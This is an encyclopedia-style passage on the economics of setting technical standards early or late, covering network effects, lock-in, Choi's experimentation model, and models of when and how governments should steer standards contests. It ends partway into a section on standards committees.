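# Anticipatory and responsive standardization: setting technical standards before or after a technology matures

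## What it means to standardize early or late

A technical standard is a written solution to a recurring coordination problem, intended for many parties to use repeatedly. It might set the width of a railway track or the amount of bacteria that a dairy may leave in its milk. Anticipatory standardization, which economists also call ex ante standardization, means writing the standard before the products it covers are mature or in wide use. Responsive standardization means writing it after practice has settled. The choice between them has come up in mobile telephony, computer networks, television, computer security and car charging, and now comes up for the tests and procedures that are supposed to keep the most capable AI systems safe.

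This definition of a standard follows *Standardization* (Grillo, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten years of research across several disciplines. The definition includes solutions to potential coordination problems as well as actual ones, so a standard can be set before anyone has had the problem it addresses.

### Compatibility and safety

A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. One example is track gauge, the distance between the two rails. A train built for one gauge cannot run on another, so a railway company gains by matching its neighbours. Within reason, any gauge will do if everybody uses it. A safety standard, such as hygiene rules for milk, limits harm to users or third parties. Its content matters in itself, so a limit that allows a dangerous amount of bacteria is bad even if every dairy in the country meets it.

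Firms also have different reasons to adopt the two kinds of standard. A railway that departs from the common gauge loses through traffic. A dairy that ignores a hygiene rule saves money, and shoppers cannot see the bacteria, so a dairy may gain little by following the rule if its competitors do not. Still, a credible assurance of quality can win customers, a benefit that Ho and O'Sullivan, in *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation*, list for quality and reliability standards in general. Another motive is to hinder rivals. Ortt and Egyedi, in *Do pre-existing standards and regulations hamper or stimulate the development and diffusion*, mention the possibility that minimum quality standards, including those for safety, are defined so that innovation becomes much more expensive for rivals.

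The two kinds also tend to differ in form. A safety standard can often specify the required result and leave the means to the manufacturer. A compatibility standard usually has to specify the design itself, because a plug fits a socket only if their dimensions match. Ho and O'Sullivan consider detailed design standards the more restrictive form and the more likely to inhibit innovation.

A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), approves a formal standard through its consensus procedure. A de facto standard is a design that dominates through use, whether or not any body has approved it. In *Multi-mode standardisation*, Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind add a third route, in which governments can impose a standard by law, and they link each route to a stage. Committees coordinate while the standard is in development and send one solution to market. Competing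 firms coordinate, if at all, while their products are already spreading. Governments can intervene at either stage. These are ideal types, and a committee can also formalize a design that already dominates the market.

### Network effects, switching costs and lock-in

A network effect is the benefit a user gets when others use the same technology. VHS and Betamax, for example, were rival home video formats in the 1970s and 1980s, and a cassette for one did not play on the other. Each new household with a VHS machine made VHS a little more useful to other owners, because they had more people to swap tapes with and shops had more reason to stock films in that format.

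A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to change technologies, in this case the price of a new recorder and a shelf of tapes that no longer play. Network effects and switching costs together can produce lock-in, in which users stay with one technology, even a worse one, because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose a better format is worth $200 to a household, a new machine and new tapes cost $150, and the household loses another $100 in value for as long as its friends and the rental shop keep the old format. A household that switches alone ends up $50 worse off, so each has good reason to stay, and the worse format survives. If everyone switched together, the $100 loss would disappear and each household would end up $50 better off.

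Producers have their own coordination problem. Wiegmann and colleagues describe how economists model it as a "battle of the sexes" game, in which each side prefers any common solution to none but wants its own to be chosen. Talks can become a war of attrition, with each side blocking agreement in the hope that the other will concede. Delay probably makes this worse, since a firm that has built factories around its design has more to lose by giving way.

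Safety standards mostly lack this pull. One dairy's milk is no safer to drink because the dairy next door uses the same test, so a hygiene rule does not spread on its own and somebody usually has to require it. Wiegmann and colleagues give milk safety standards in Latin America as an example of standardization by government alone. Switching costs can still arise once laboratories have bought equipment for one test and inspectors have learned to read its results. A better test then has to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing the old one.

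### Sherif's three types

Mostafa Hashem Sherif worked at the telephone company AT&T from 1983 until 2017 and took part in the standards work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to ITU's short biography, *Mostafa Hashem Sherif*. In *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology*, Sherif (2001) gave planners tools for decisions such as when to write a standard and how detailed to make it. He related the timing of standards to the S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance over time. Performance improves slowly while engineers learn to make the technology work, then rapidly, then levels off as the design nears its limits. Eventually a newer technology starts its own curve and overtakes the old one.

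Anticipatory standards come early in a technology's development. As Ho and O'Sullivan describe the scheme, these standards define the concepts, features and components that engineers need before they can run trials. Communications technologies often require them because a telephone cannot be tested until it can reach another telephone. Ho and O'Sullivan's examples include Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between devices, and ISDN, an early digital telephone network. The people writing such standards have to guess what users will want, and when they guess poorly, they tend to include irrelevant details that make every product more complicated. The suggested remedy is to define the scope well and include only the smallest set of features that will get a market going.

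Committees write participatory standards alongside the technology's development, on the steep part of the curve. Firms build and sell early products while the committee refines the text to keep up with them. One example is V.90, the ITU's recommendation for modems that carried data over ordinary telephone lines at up to 56 kilobits per second. In *Standards' Dynamics Through An Innovation Lens*, Egyedi and Sherif (2008) use the term "enabling" for standards at this point on the curve, which describes their effect on the market, while "participatory" describes how the committee works.

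Responsive standards are set when a technology is near maturity. By then a product has sold with some success, and the standards committee codifies it or specifies the quality of service buyers can expect. The committee's members can draw on years of experience, and the standard spreads know-how that only a few firms had before.

Many standards combine more than one approach. European bodies agreed on the specifications for GSM, a mobile phone system, before the phones existed. The specifications were anticipatory because they laid down a platform for later growth, and participatory because the people who wrote them took account of feedback from the market.

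Sherif (2009) matched the types to kinds of innovation. Where both the technology and the chain of firms supplying it are new, he proposed anticipatory standards as a way to manage risk. Where both are established and firms are making small improvements, he proposed responsive standards, which bring costs down. He assigned the middle type to cases in between, such as a familiar technology that reaches customers through a new set of suppliers. He was right to put "ideal" in quotation marks when he presented this scheme, because it is a practitioner's advice and he offered no count of how standards of each type had fared.

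### Two clocks

Whether a standard is early depends on adoption as well as performance, which the S-curve measures. Ortt and Egyedi plot the cumulative share of users who have adopted a product over its life, and they divide that life into phases. The development phase runs from the first working demonstration to the first product on sale. In the adaptation phase, firms sell small batches to particular groups of customers, withdraw some products, and try again with others. In earlier work, Ortt found this phase in 80% of cases, with an average length of about a decade. The stabilization phase begins when industrial production starts and adoption takes off. Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf (2012) summarize a related theory, in which a technical breakthrough starts an "era of ferment" where rival designs compete until one becomes dominant, after which change is incremental.

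"Early" can therefore mean early in the development of a design or early in its adoption. Development is measured by how much engineers still expect to change. Adoption is measured by how many people and firms have bought the design, built on it or trained for it, and would have to pay to switch. In the simplest case the two advance together, from prototypes with no users to a finished design with a mass market, but one can also run ahead of the other. Ortt and Egyedi observe that medicines often take a long time to develop and then spread immediately once they have passed every step. A manufacturing standard finished on the day a new drug launches is therefore late in the drug's development but early in its adoption. Dynamite, by contrast, was on the market within a year of its invention, with no long period of small-scale trials, so a committee that met two or three years later would probably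 have found an immature design that already had many committed users.

A committee is in an awkward position when a design is immature but users have already committed to it. The committee knows little, so it is more likely to choose poorly, and users' commitments make any choice harder to reverse.

The calendar date is a poor guide to whether a standard is early or late. Ho and O'Sullivan separate real time from position in the life cycle, and point out that a large system contains many component technologies, each with its own life cycle. Different industries can also be at different points at the same time. Sherif depicted the spread of network services as trailing sales of core network equipment by four to ten years. A standard that codifies settled practice for switch makers may therefore still be a forecast for the telephone companies that buy the switches. This is presumably one reason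 why Sherif says in *Standards for Telecommunication Services* that the proper scope of a standard depends on when in the life cycle it is written.

### The turn to anticipatory standards

For most of the industrial age, committees set standards late. According to Ho and O'Sullivan, their usual job was to reduce the number of variants already on sale. In the 1980s, standards bodies became interested in writing standards in advance, because the parts of computer and telephone systems had to work together from the start. In *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, Byrne and Golder give two further motives for the late 1980s. Traditional bodies had trouble keeping up with the rapid growth of new computing technology, and writing standards ahead of it looked like a way to cope. They also hoped that a standard that existed before the products would be a "change agent", guiding a market that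 might otherwise settle on an inferior de facto standard.

Byrne and Golder examine the framework standard for the Information Resource Dictionary System, which ISO issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An information resource dictionary is a catalogue of an organization's own data: what each item means, where it is stored and which programs use it. The framework was meant to give these catalogues a common structure so that software from different suppliers could share them. Publishing the standard could not achieve this by itself. Products already conform to a responsive standard when it is published, but an anticipatory standard gains adopters only afterwards, which is why its diffusion is the thing to study.

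OSI, an international design for computer networks, dates from the same period. It lost to TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet, but interest in setting standards before a technology matures continued. In *An Empirical Analysis of Development Processes for Anticipatory Standards*, Mitra, Purao and colleagues (2005) still described the procedures of information technology standards bodies as moving away from their traditional forms.

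### The two risks

A committee that sets a standard early risks choosing a poor design, because nobody has much experience with the alternatives yet. If users adopt the standard, network effects and switching costs then make it hard to replace. It can also hold back later technologies. Ortt and Egyedi cite the jet engine, which met resistance in Germany and Britain at the start of the Second World War because both air forces were organized around propeller aircraft.

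If the committee waits until it knows enough to choose well, rival designs may already have users and factories behind them, and their owners may refuse to give way. The usual example is television, which has had several incompatible transmission systems. If one firm's design has already won, the committee can do little except write it down, and the firm may hold a monopoly that slows the move to anything better. Even if the rivals eventually agree, buyers will have been confused in the meantime and manufacturers will have gone without economies of scale.

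An early standard can also help products that its writers never imagined. Text messages, for example, travelled over a channel that the designers of ISDN had intended only for controlling traffic. Ortt and Egyedi studied fifty radically new products introduced since 1850 and found that the adaptation phase was significantly shorter where usable standards and regulations already existed in the industry. They found no such effect on the development phase. Their result supports early standards only indirectly, because the rules existed before the products and were not written for them. It does not show how a product fares when a committee writes a standard for it early.

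When a subject is still under development or lacks sufficient consensus, standards bodies can issue a technical specification or a similar document of lower standing, and keep the full international standard for mature subjects, as Ho and O'Sullivan explain. This makes the choice of when to standardize easier but does not remove it, because firms may build on a provisional text as readily as on a final one. The choice still requires weighing the value of a better design later against the drawbacks of having no common design now. The economist Jay Pil Choi modeled this trade-off formally as a decision between choosing at once and experimenting first.

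## Choi's model of choosing now or experimenting first

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) considers two users, who could be firms or households, and two incompatible technologies, A and B, over two periods. Each technology has a fixed value per period, the same for both users, but they learn it only after one of them has used the technology for a period. Before either technology has been tried, A and B look equally promising.

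The model also includes a network benefit, D, which each user gains in a period when the other uses the same technology. A safety standard often has little or no D, so the model fits compatibility standards better. The switching cost is s, and the discount factor, d, is the weight that users give to the second period relative to the first. At d = 0.5, a gain in the second period counts half as much as the same gain in the first.

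The users meet before the first period, when neither has a stake in A or B. They can agree to adopt the same technology at once, which is anticipatory standardization. Each then receives D in both periods, but they choose without knowing which technology is better and may pick the worse one. Choi assumes that the switching cost, s, is high enough that they keep their choice even if it disappoints, because the expected benefit of the untried technology is too small to justify switching.

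Alternatively, they can each try a different technology. They then go without D in the first period, learn both values, and decide separately whether to switch. If the user of the worse technology moves to the better one, the result is ex post standardization.

The model also applies to firms that develop their own technology. For them, agreeing at once means developing it jointly, as Sony and Philips did with the compact disc. Experimenting means developing it separately, as the same two companies did with the incompatible MiniDisc and digital compact cassette.

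### Why convergence is too rare

Suppose the users have tried one technology each, and A turns out to be worth 10 and B 16.5. The switching cost is 8 and the network benefit is 1. The second period can go four ways:

| Who switches | Payoff to the user who tried A | Payoff to the user who tried B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| The user of A | 9.5 | 17.5 | 27 |
| The user of B | 11 | 3 | 14 |
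| Both | 8.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

The total is highest if the user of A moves to B. But that user would gain 6.5 in quality and 1 in network benefit and pay 8 to switch, a net loss of 0.5, and so stays with A. The user of B would have gained 1 from the move, but the user of A has no reason to take this into account. Nobody switches, although the move would have added 0.5 to the total.

In general, when D is no larger than s, a user switches only if the gap between the two values is at least s − D. But the switch gives D to both users, so together they gain once the gap exceeds s − 2D. Here the thresholds are 7 and 6, so the users miss a worthwhile switch whenever the gap falls between those numbers. The range of missed switches is as wide as D, so a stronger network benefit makes convergence more likely but also widens this range.

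Below the lower threshold, the users are right to remain incompatible, because the technologies are so close in value that switching is not worthwhile. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, point to many prominent cases of lasting incompatibility and illustrate its causes with railway gauges, modems, operating systems and instant messaging. Such cases fit Choi's result but do not establish it, because one would also have to know that the gap in value was large enough to make switching worthwhile.

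The user of B could solve the problem by paying the user of A between 0.5 and 1 to switch. Choi rules out such payments, citing the economist H. Landis Gabel's remark that they are far more common in economics journals than in industry. A promise by the user of A before the trial to switch would not help either, since the user of A would lose by keeping it. Convergence becomes even rarer if whoever adopted the winning technology first gets more than half of the combined network benefit. With a gap of 7.2, the user of A would normally switch, but if a latecomer receives only half of D, the threshold rises from 7 to 7.5 and the user of A no longer gains by switching.

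When D is larger than s, a user would rather switch than be left alone, but would prefer the other to switch. If the two technologies are close in value, the users may settle on the worse one, or both may hold out. Take D = 10, s = 8 and a gap in value of 1. In the equilibrium where each user decides at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent, neither switches about 81% of the time, although moving to the better technology would add 13 in total. Choi sets this case aside for the rest of the analysis because he has no good theory of which equilibrium users would reach. He also argues that they could agree beforehand to move to the better technology, and that neither would later have a reason to break the agreement.

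### Why users then standardize too early

Choi concludes that users standardize too early overall, because they foresee that they would converge too rarely after a trial.

If users agree on one technology at once, they have no second-period decision to get wrong, so the value of early agreement does not depend on how well they would converge after a trial. Experimenting is worth less when users expect to miss some worthwhile switches. The risk of missed convergence can therefore only make early agreement more attractive relative to experimenting. In some cases, it leads users to settle on a standard immediately, even though experimenting would be best if they could count on each other to switch when they should. Choi (1996) states the same conclusion in the abstract of the published version, *Standardization and experimentation*.

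Users standardize "too early" only compared with an ideal in which somebody, such as a public authority, could ensure that they made every worthwhile switch. Since nobody can, they are right to standardize early. They have identical prospects when they meet, so whatever is best for one is best for both. Forbidding early standards would leave them worse off unless something also changed at the later stage, for example if switching became cheaper or the owner of the better technology could pay for the other's move.

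### When experimenting is worth it

Choi works out the comparison for a case in which each technology has either a high or a low value, with equal chances. The gain per user from experimenting rather than agreeing at once is

−[1 + d(1 + r)/2]D + [d(1 − r)/4](gap − s)

where the gap is the difference between the high and low values and r is the correlation between the two technologies' values. At r = 0, learning the value of A gives no clue to the value of B. At r = 1 the two values always match.

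The first part of the formula is the loss of compatibility. Each user always loses D in the first period and, with probability (1 + r)/2, loses it again in the second because the values match and nobody switches. The second part is the gain from learning. With probability (1 − r)/2 the values differ, and both users end up on the better technology. If they had agreed at once, they would have had an even chance of picking it, so each gains half the gap in value on average. Only one of them has to switch, so the average cost per user is half of s.

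Take d = 1, s = 8 and a gap of 15, with values of 5 and 20. Over the two periods each user can expect:

| D | r | Agreeing at once | Experimenting | Gain from experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27 | 27.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 29 | 27.75 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27 | 26.125 | −0.875 |

At D = 1 and r = 0, trying both technologies is slightly better than choosing one now. Doubling the network benefit makes trying both worse, because users give up more in the trial period and again whenever the values match. The case for an early standard is therefore strongest in networks where compatibility matters most. Raising the correlation to 0.5 also makes trying both worse, because the technologies then turn out alike three times in four and a trial is less likely to reveal a better one. Two designs built on the same method could be this closely correlated, so trying both is more worthwhile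 when the designs rest on different principles.

Experimenting also loses its advantage if users are impatient, because they lose compatibility immediately and benefit from knowing more only later. In the first row, the gain disappears once d falls to 0.8. A switching cost of 9 instead of 8 would also eliminate it. A larger gap between good and bad outcomes increases the gain, and Choi concludes that experimentation is more valuable for riskier technologies.

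In all three rows the users make every switch worth making, so the numbers show the trade-off but not the bias towards early standards. The bias appears in an example with a third possible outcome, where d = 1, s = 8 and D = 1 as before and the weaker technology always has the same value. There is a 40% chance that the better technology is worth 15.75 more, a 40% chance that it is worth 6.5 more, and a 20% chance that the two are equal. If users made every worthwhile switch, experimenting would leave each of them 0.05 better off than agreeing at once. But nobody switches when the gap is 6.5, which leaves each user 0.25 worse off in that case and 0.1 worse off on average. Experimenting therefore leaves each user 0.05 worse off than agreeing at once, so they standardize early. The amounts are tiny because, in this example, users miss worthwhile switches only within a narrow range of gaps. Choi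 proves the direction of the bias but does not estimate its size in any real market.

### Testing the assumptions

Choi leaves out converters, which let users of one technology reach the network of another. With a cheap converter, users could try both technologies without giving up all of D, and would have less need to converge afterwards. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, add that with converters no one party has to bear the full cost of switching, and that converters can avoid a long deadlock over a common standard. For instance, most media player software can read several file formats.

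Choi (1995), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, examines a market where a new technology arrives and a converter bought by users of either the old or the new technology benefits both groups. Each group would rather the other paid. Owners of the old technology also delay because the new network is too small at first to be worth reaching. In the simplest version of the model, when they are the ones who should buy, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone. In other cases the wrong group pays. Choi also cites an earlier model in which the availability of converters reduces compatibility. Converters can make experimentation less costly, but users again tend to ignore how their own spending benefits others.

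The assumption that one trial reveals everything also favours experimentation. If a trial gives only a rough indication of value, users have to decide when to stop as well as whether to start, and they lose D in every further period without a common standard. Choi attributes the switching cost to skills and equipment specific to one technology. Users accumulate both, so the switching cost probably rises in the meantime. Buyers who fear choosing the losing design may not buy at all. Farrell and Simcoe cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed DVD adoption. Choi's users cannot wait, so the model omits this effect.

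Choi treats the value of each technology as fixed, but rivalry may raise it. Firms that share a standard can copy each other's improvements, so they have less reason to invest in research. Cabral and Salant show that two standards can be a "necessary evil" to keep research spending high, and that consumers are better off with two standards under some conditions.

Users may also be able to standardize part of a system and experiment with the rest. Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, value a standard partly by the choices it leaves open, as an investor values an option to buy later. They favour highly modular standards, which let designers try several versions of one component in parallel and replace it without disturbing the others. Choi's model doesn't allow for partial standardization because it treats each technology as indivisible.

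The users don't disagree over who tries which technology because the technologies have equal prospects at the start. If one were risky and had a lower average value, trying it might still be worthwhile for the group because it could turn out to be extremely good, but nobody would want to be the one who tries it.

In a companion paper, *Herd behavior, the "Penguin effect", and the suppression of informational diffusion*, Choi (1994) lets the technologies differ in risk. Users choose one after another and cannot switch later. Anyone who tries an unknown technology reveals its value to later users, who may then avoid it. Suppose there are eleven users, and each gains 1 for every other user of the same technology. Everybody knows that A is worth 10 on its own. B could be worth anything from 4 to 20, with an average of 12. A first user who takes A can count on 20, because nobody who follows will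 find B worth the risk. A first user who takes B will be left alone if it turns out to be worth less than 9, and so can expect only about 18.9. The first user therefore takes A, everyone else does the same, and nobody finds out what B is worth. If all eleven had committed to B, each could have expected 22.

In this setting, an early standard is valuable because it stops later users from deserting when they learn more. In the two-period model, its main drawback is that it fixes the choice before anyone has learned more. Whether early agreement is hasty therefore depends partly on whether users would have experimented without it, and when the technologies are unequal, they may well not have.

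The users in Choi's model also reach agreement instantly and at no cost. That is plausible for two users with identical interests, but less so for a standards committee. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 1990 survey by the US National Research Council in which people who worked on standards considered delay a major problem. They also report that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, grew as the internet became commercial. This supports Choi's view that agreement is easier before participants have built up their own interests. A drawback of starting early is that firms have little reason to contribute technology when they see no market for it yet, so anticipatory standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories.

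Choi acknowledges that the work of writing a standard could reverse the bias. If outsiders can use the result without paying, each firm may leave the work to others, and early standards will be too rare. In Belleflamme's *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* (2000), two players choose between a mature de facto standard and a committee's formal standard that is still developing, on the premise that formal standards are better but slower. Users must therefore wait for the committee's standard, whereas in Choi's model agreement comes before knowledge.

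The claim that convergence is too rare requires fewer assumptions than the claim that users standardize too early. It requires only that a user bears the whole cost of switching but receives part of the benefit, and that nobody can make up the difference. The claim about early standards also requires that users are willing to experiment and can agree easily. If either condition fails, users may standardize too late instead.

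### What an untried alternative cannot show

Choi wrote partly in reply to Ian Lifchus, who in 1986 compared ISDN with local area networks, which connect computers within a building or site. ISDN's planners dealt with compatibility from the start, whereas makers of local network equipment sold incompatible versions first and worked on standards later. This made it hard to connect different groups of local network users. Lifchus concluded that early standardization was better. Choi objected that Lifchus was judging a decision made under uncertainty by what people learned afterwards.

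In the two-value example with D = 1 and r = 0, experimenting is better on average, but half the time the two technologies turn out to be equally good. In those cases, the users have gone without compatibility and learned nothing that helps them. Choi judges the decision by what the users knew when they made it, so experimenting was still the better choice, even if it looks like a mistake from the outcome alone.

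An early choice is much harder to fault. If the two users agree on A and it proves to be worth 5, they never find out whether B would have been worth 20. Choi suggests that this may be why people usually associate standardization with success, because when users standardize at once, there is no evidence that could show they chose badly. He also warns against reading a lack of standards in a young industry as failure, since users may have chosen to experiment. Equally, an early standard may reflect fear of later entrenchment and be weak evidence of the design's merits.

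The missing evidence makes real cases hard to resolve. Economists still disagree, for example, about whether the QWERTY keyboard shows that markets can settle on an inferior design. Farrell and Simcoe write that it would help to study cases in which chance gave one technology an early lead over another of clearly different quality, but that such natural experiments are difficult to find.

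## Models and survey evidence on when a public authority should step in

In Choi's model, users agree on a standard too early because nobody can make them converge after a trial. A government might be able to make them converge by ordering the losing side to switch or by paying for the switch, but it would also have to decide when to act. The economist Paul David argued in the 1980s that every possible time to act has some drawback.

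### David's dilemma

David summarized the problem in the title of a 1986 working paper, "Narrow windows, blind giants, and angry orphans". The narrow window is the short period early in a contest between designs when a modest intervention, such as one large government order, can still decide which design wins. The blind giant is the government, which has the most influence during that period, when few users have committed to a design, but also knows the least about the designs because hardly anyone has used them. Angry orphans are the users of a losing design, who gradually lose access to new products and support for it.

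Suppose a government had chosen between VHS and Betamax when each format had sold a thousand recorders. The choice would have left at most a thousand households with a recorder for the rejected format, but the government would have had little idea which format people would prefer. Ten years later it would have known a great deal about both, but rejecting VHS would have left millions of households with a recorder for the rejected format.

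In *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987), David suggested that policy could at least try to delay the market's commitment. Postponing the standard is not enough to do this. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, he warns that holding back a standard to encourage more research can slow the use of technologies that depend on compatibility. A de facto standard may emerge anyway, and users may later find that it was a poor one. A government that wants to keep the choice open therefore has to influence what people adopt, for example by buying the design that is falling behind.

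### Steering users who arrive one at a time

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer work out when a government should intervene in a contest between two standards, and how strongly. In their model, users arrive one by one and each adopts standard A or standard B. Neither standard has an owner, and they cost the same. A user gets a value of 1 from the standard they prefer and 0 from the other, plus a network benefit, w, for each existing user of the standard they choose.

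If w = 0.1 and A has 30 users while B has 24, a newcomer who prefers B would get 3 from A and 3.4 from B, and so chooses B. Once A's lead exceeds 10, the network benefit outweighs that preference, so every newcomer chooses A and the market is locked in. In general, lock-in occurs when the lead exceeds 1/w.

In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, the better of the two standards is the one most users prefer. The authority knows that one standard is better but not which. It can see how many people have adopted each, and it can intervene once, by deciding which standard the next few users adopt. In practice it might do so through subsidies, regulation or its own purchases.

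An authority that cares only about the present should back the leading technology immediately if its lead is large enough. Suppose the next user in the example prefers B. Joining B gives the user 3.4 and B's existing users a combined 2.4, for a total of 5.8. Joining A gives the user 3 and A's existing users a combined 3, for a total of 6. The user would choose B, but the group is better off by 0.2 if the authority steers the user to A. Waiting has no value to this authority because it would only help people who have not arrived yet.

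A very patient authority cares almost entirely about later users, so it wants the market to lock in to the better standard, however long that takes. Cabral and Kretschmer show that it should wait until the leading standard is about to lock in, then steer enough users to the trailing standard to halve the lead. If the lead is six adoptions, the authority should steer three users.

How patient an authority should be depends partly on the technology. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that an authority should have taken a long view of colour television in the 1950s, because nothing was likely to replace television and most of its viewers were still to come. Digital audio tape had a much shorter expected life, so its existing users deserved more weight.

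### Why half the lead

An authority that knows only how many people have chosen each standard may have reason to help the one that is behind, even though the leader is probably ahead because more people like it. If the leader is better, it will probably recover from a modest setback and win anyway. If it is worse and merely had a lucky start, the setback gives the market time to correct the mistake.

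Suppose 55% of users prefer the better standard and the market locks in at a lead of 10. Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas then give these results:

| Lead when the authority acts | Users steered to the trailing standard | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 88.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 90.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 93.0% |

At a lead of 6, the leader has a 77% chance of being the better standard. Steering users doesn't change this figure, because steered adoptions don't reveal what users prefer. If the authority steered users to the leader until it locked in, the better standard would win only 77% of the time. Steering six users the other way, to level the two standards, would leave the chance at 88.1%, the same as doing nothing, and would erase a lead that the leader had probably earned. At half the lead, steering one more user would add as much to the risk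 of overturning a good leader as it would remove from the risk of confirming a bad one. The rule holds whatever share of users prefers the better standard, provided each standard was initially equally likely to be the better one.

The last column also shows why the advice is to wait. A larger lead is better evidence of what users prefer, and a patient authority loses nothing by letting the lead grow while the market is still open. Even the best possible intervention, however, brings only a modest improvement. If 60% of users preferred the better standard, it would win 98.3% of the time without intervention and 99.6% of the time with it.

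Most authorities fall between these extremes of patience. Backing the leading technology helps present users and backing the lagging one helps future users, so an authority that cares about both may do best by leaving the market alone. Cabral and Kretschmer think Europe's early mobile phone mandate and America's hands-off approach could reflect different degrees of patience, though they allow that one side may have been wrong.

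Their other examples show that a small intervention can have lasting effects, good or bad. The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines, and the design was already locked in by the time a civilian market for nuclear power emerged. The economist Robin Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to the alternatives. The US Department of Agriculture sponsored integrated pest management for a limited period, and farmers kept using it afterwards. Cowan and Philip Gunby judged this method the best choice for welfare. These cases illustrate lock-in but do not test the half-the-lead rule, because neither agency was trying to follow it.

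Under this rule, a perfectly patient authority also gives almost no weight to "angry orphans", the users it steers to a standard that later loses, because they are few compared with future users. A real government would hear from them and might owe them compensation for having encouraged their choice.

### When nobody knows where the barrier is

In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, the authority knows how large a lead will lock in the market. A real authority would have to estimate it, and if the estimate is too high, the advice to wait can be useless. Suppose the market locks in at a lead of 6, but the authority thinks it locks in at 14. It waits for a lead of 14 and then steers 7 users, half the lead, to the trailing standard. The leader is still 7 ahead, so the next user adopts it regardless of preference. The authority would have had to steer at least 9 users to reopen the contest, and 11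 to cut the lead to 3. Had it acted when the lead was 6, steering 3 users would have cut the lead to 3.

The authority would also misread the evidence. After lock-in, even people who prefer the trailing standard adopt the leader, so further growth in the lead is not evidence of what users prefer. If 55% of users prefer the better standard, a lead of 14 users in an open market would mean a 94% chance that the leader was better. After lock-in, the same lead would mean only a 77% chance, because the last informative choice came at a lead of 6. The authority can therefore remain unsure which standard is better after the window for intervention has closed, even with plenty of adoption figures.

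The half-the-lead rule does not depend on the barrier, so an authority can apply it at any time while the market is open. An authority that is unsure of the barrier would probably do better to act early and accept a smaller improvement. In the table, acting at a lead of 6 instead of 10 lowers the better standard's chance of winning by less than three percentage points, a small loss compared with the risk of acting after the market has closed.

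When network effects are weak, the barrier is further away and the authority has far longer to learn. At w = 0.01, lock-in takes a lead of 100. A safety standard with no network benefit has no such barrier.

### What early agreement does to research

The two standards in Cabral and Kretschmer's model never improve, but in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization*, Cabral and Salant (2007) let each firm improve its design by spending on research. This gives an authority a reason to be wary of an early mandate. Suppose an improvement costs 6 and brings in 10. A firm with its own incompatible design keeps all 10, so it invests. If two firms share a standard and split the benefit equally, the one that pays for the research receives only 5 and loses money. Each firm would rather wait for the other to pay, so the improvement may never happen.

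Firms may therefore stay incompatible on purpose, giving up network benefits now in return for faster progress. Two incompatible designs alone do not show that the firms have failed to coordinate, and an authority that forces compatibility may remove the firms' reason to improve either design.

This complicates David's warning about delay but does not refute it. An authority would need to compare the harm from delay where compatibility matters with the harm from early agreement where much of the improvement is still to come, and do so for the industry in question. David reached a similar view about technology policy in general, and called for detailed assessments of each industry instead of one prescription for all.

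### Standards for products that do not exist yet

A government can also write a standard before anyone has a working product, sometimes to help a domestic firm that is behind in a research race. Jensen and Thursby (1991) show in *Patent Races, Product Standards, and International Competition* that such a standard may be worth announcing but become undesirable before it has had any of its intended effect.

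In their model, a foreign firm is developing product A, and a domestic firm is developing product B, a somewhat inferior substitute. Nobody knows which will arrive first. The domestic government makes B the standard, which bars A from sale in the country. Once both products exist, the domestic firm has a monopoly at home, and its extra profit may outweigh what consumers lose. But if A arrives first, consumers can buy neither product until B is ready.

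Jensen and Thursby give an example with simple demand curves. With the numbers they suggest, the benefit per year to the domestic country, counting its consumers and its firm but leaving out research costs, is as follows:

| Products discovered so far | No standard | B as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Only A | 24.5 | 0 |
| Both | 37.8 | 39.3 |

The standard eventually gains the country 1.5 a year, but if A is discovered first, it costs the country 24.5 a year until B is ready. Suppose each product takes two years to discover on average and the government discounts the future at 5% a year. Valued at the date of the first discovery, the standard is worth a total of about 27 to the country if B comes first and costs it about 17 if A does. The two cases are equally likely, so the government has good reason to announce the standard beforehand. But if A then comes first,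 the government will want to withdraw it.

Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Firms can foresee the withdrawal, so the announcement may not influence their research as the government intended. Jensen and Thursby cite the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which reversed its decision on a colour television standard in the 1950s after a superior system appeared.

Jensen and Thursby propose making the standard conditional from the start. If the foreign firm discovers A, A becomes the standard, provided the firm licenses it to the domestic firm for a small fee set by the government. If the foreign firm refuses, B becomes the standard once it exists. In the example, the foreign firm accepts because it would otherwise lose the market when B arrived. Both firms then sell A, and the domestic country gets about 81 a year before paying the fee. Under their conditions, this policy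 leaves the country better off at every stage than having no policy.

A drawback of the contingent standard is that the domestic firm may abandon its research and wait for the licence, in which case B may never exist. The model concerns standards that exclude a rival's product for national advantage, and the loss would be smaller if a cheap adapter could make A comply. But any early rule that requires a particular design could cause the same kind of loss, since the design it excludes may be the first to work.

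### Letting a committee fight it out

A government can also leave the choice to a standards committee, whose members may know more about the designs than it does. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models such a committee as a war of attrition between two firms. Each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. The committee needs consensus, and the firms can neither pay each other to agree nor compromise between the designs, so the process ends when one firm concedes.

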